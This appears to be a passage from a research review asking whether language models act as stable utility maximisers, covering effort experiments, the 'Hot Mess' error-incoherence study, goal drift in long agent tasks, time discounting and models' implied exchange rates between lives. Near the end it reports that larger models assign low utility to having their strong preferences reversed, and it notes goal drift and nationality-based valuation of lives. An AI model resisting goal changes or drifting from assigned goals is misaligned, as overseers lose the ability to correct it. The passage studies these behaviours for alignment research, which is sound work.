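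The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The table shows how often they preferred the text written for the top-third outcome, excluding ties.

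| First version of the prompt | Second version | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to try harder | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent figure is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the result, and the models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving a thousand human lives than when offered nothing.

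This doesn't mean that the models broke an axiom. Suppose trying harder raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. An expected utility maximiser tries harder if

0.1 × (utility gained if the outcome happens) > cost of trying harder

so it should never work less for a better outcome, and at some point should work more. It could ignore the difference if effort cost it nothing, but it would then do its best every time, and the instruction to try harder wouldn't have improved the texts. It could also ignore the difference if it didn't believe that anyone would pay out.

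A reader of *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, suggested that the models may not have believed the prompts. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect the work, although they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The effect of harmful outcomes doesn't settle the question, because training may make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions something like a bioweapon, whether or not it believes the story. Another reader asked whether the models were already doing their best. They apparently were on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where urging them to try harder made no difference, so the researchers switched to writing tasks.

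Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences inferred from paired choices aren't evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. They didn't test the most capable models because of the cost. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities the models recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

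### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a model with no stable goal may fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure the balance between the two. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

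Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For programming tasks, the error is the average squared shortfall from passing every test.

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always | never | 0.5 | 0 |
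| B | half the time | half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but A always fails in the same way, while B's failures are partly random. C is by far the most reliable but has the highest error-incoherence.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed software. Across these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also found more random errors in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, so the problem with model C can't easily explain this result either.

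The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Their remaining errors on easy questions were less random than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random or more so, though that trend was noisy. Combining several attempts and allowing more reasoning each reduced error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues took the overall pattern to mean that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

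*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a ratio can't support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it rarely errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The post adds that the paper's assumptions nearly rule out models that deliberately hide their goals. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, replied that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments to predict how superintelligent systems will fail. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models, so they are weak evidence about the models.

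Bias and variance are also hard to interpret as evidence about utility maximisation, because they measure distance from the researchers' target. An agent with its own stable goal might be indifferent between several wrong answers and choose among them at random. Its errors would then vary a great deal even though its preferences satisfied all the utility axioms.

### Agents that act over long periods

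Most of these experiments ask for a single answer or a short piece of work. Mazeika and colleagues measured GPT-4o mini's utilities at ten points as it read through long software logs, and found very little drift. But the logs were unrelated to the outcomes, and the model was reading rather than pursuing a goal. Wang and colleagues gave their models free time with web access and a command line. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, but sessions lasted at most ten turns.

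*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies longer tasks. It builds on a 2025 experiment by Arike and colleagues, in which several models gradually departed from their assigned goals while trading simulated stocks, mainly because they continued patterns in the text they had already read. The newer paper tests more recent models and concludes that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals. A fixed utility function could account for this if each outcome included everything the agent had read, but, as with the fruit trader, it would fit the drift without predicting it.

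Attitudes to delay can cause a similar change. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Suppose an agent values a sum n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because they are worth $470 and $455 to it. If it still discounts from the present a year later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. A questionnaire given on a single occasion can't show whether a model would do this.

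### What a utility model would have to predict

Predicting more choices from the same list is a fairly easy test. A stronger one is whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but leaves many answers unexplained. The utilities had no predictive power in the essay competition, a more demanding test of the same kind because the models had to act on their rankings without being asked about them.

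Utilities should also predict trade-offs that nobody has yet offered. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of saving N lives often follows a simple curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They calculated from such curves that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Arctotherium later repeated the exercise with a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Zhou and Ackerman also found large differences by nationality and religion in their seven models, so the pattern isn't confined to GPT-4o.

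On the same logarithmic curve, the utility of saving 100 people is exactly halfway between the utilities of saving 10 and 1,000, so a model with these utilities should be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 10 or 1,000. Someone who values every life equally would take the gamble, which saves 505 people on average. The lottery results suggest that more capable models would come closer to this indifference, but those results are from early 2025, and the newer experiments on task choice and effort didn't offer gambles.

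An agent with a stable goal should also object to having that goal changed, because its future self would then work for something else. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by adding outcomes in which the model's preference between two things has reversed. If a model strongly prefers one thing to another, it should assign low utility to a reversal of that preference, while reversing a weak preference should hardly matter. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The researchers stress that this doesn't show current models actively resisting changes, since the models only compared descriptions of outcomes.

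*Utility Engineering* also reports an experiment that changed a model's preferences directly, by training Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The training adjusted the weights regardless of the model's preferences, so the model had no opportunity to resist. A proper test of resistance would give a model a long task, tell it that someone is about to change its goal, and see whether it gives up any progress on the task to prevent the change.
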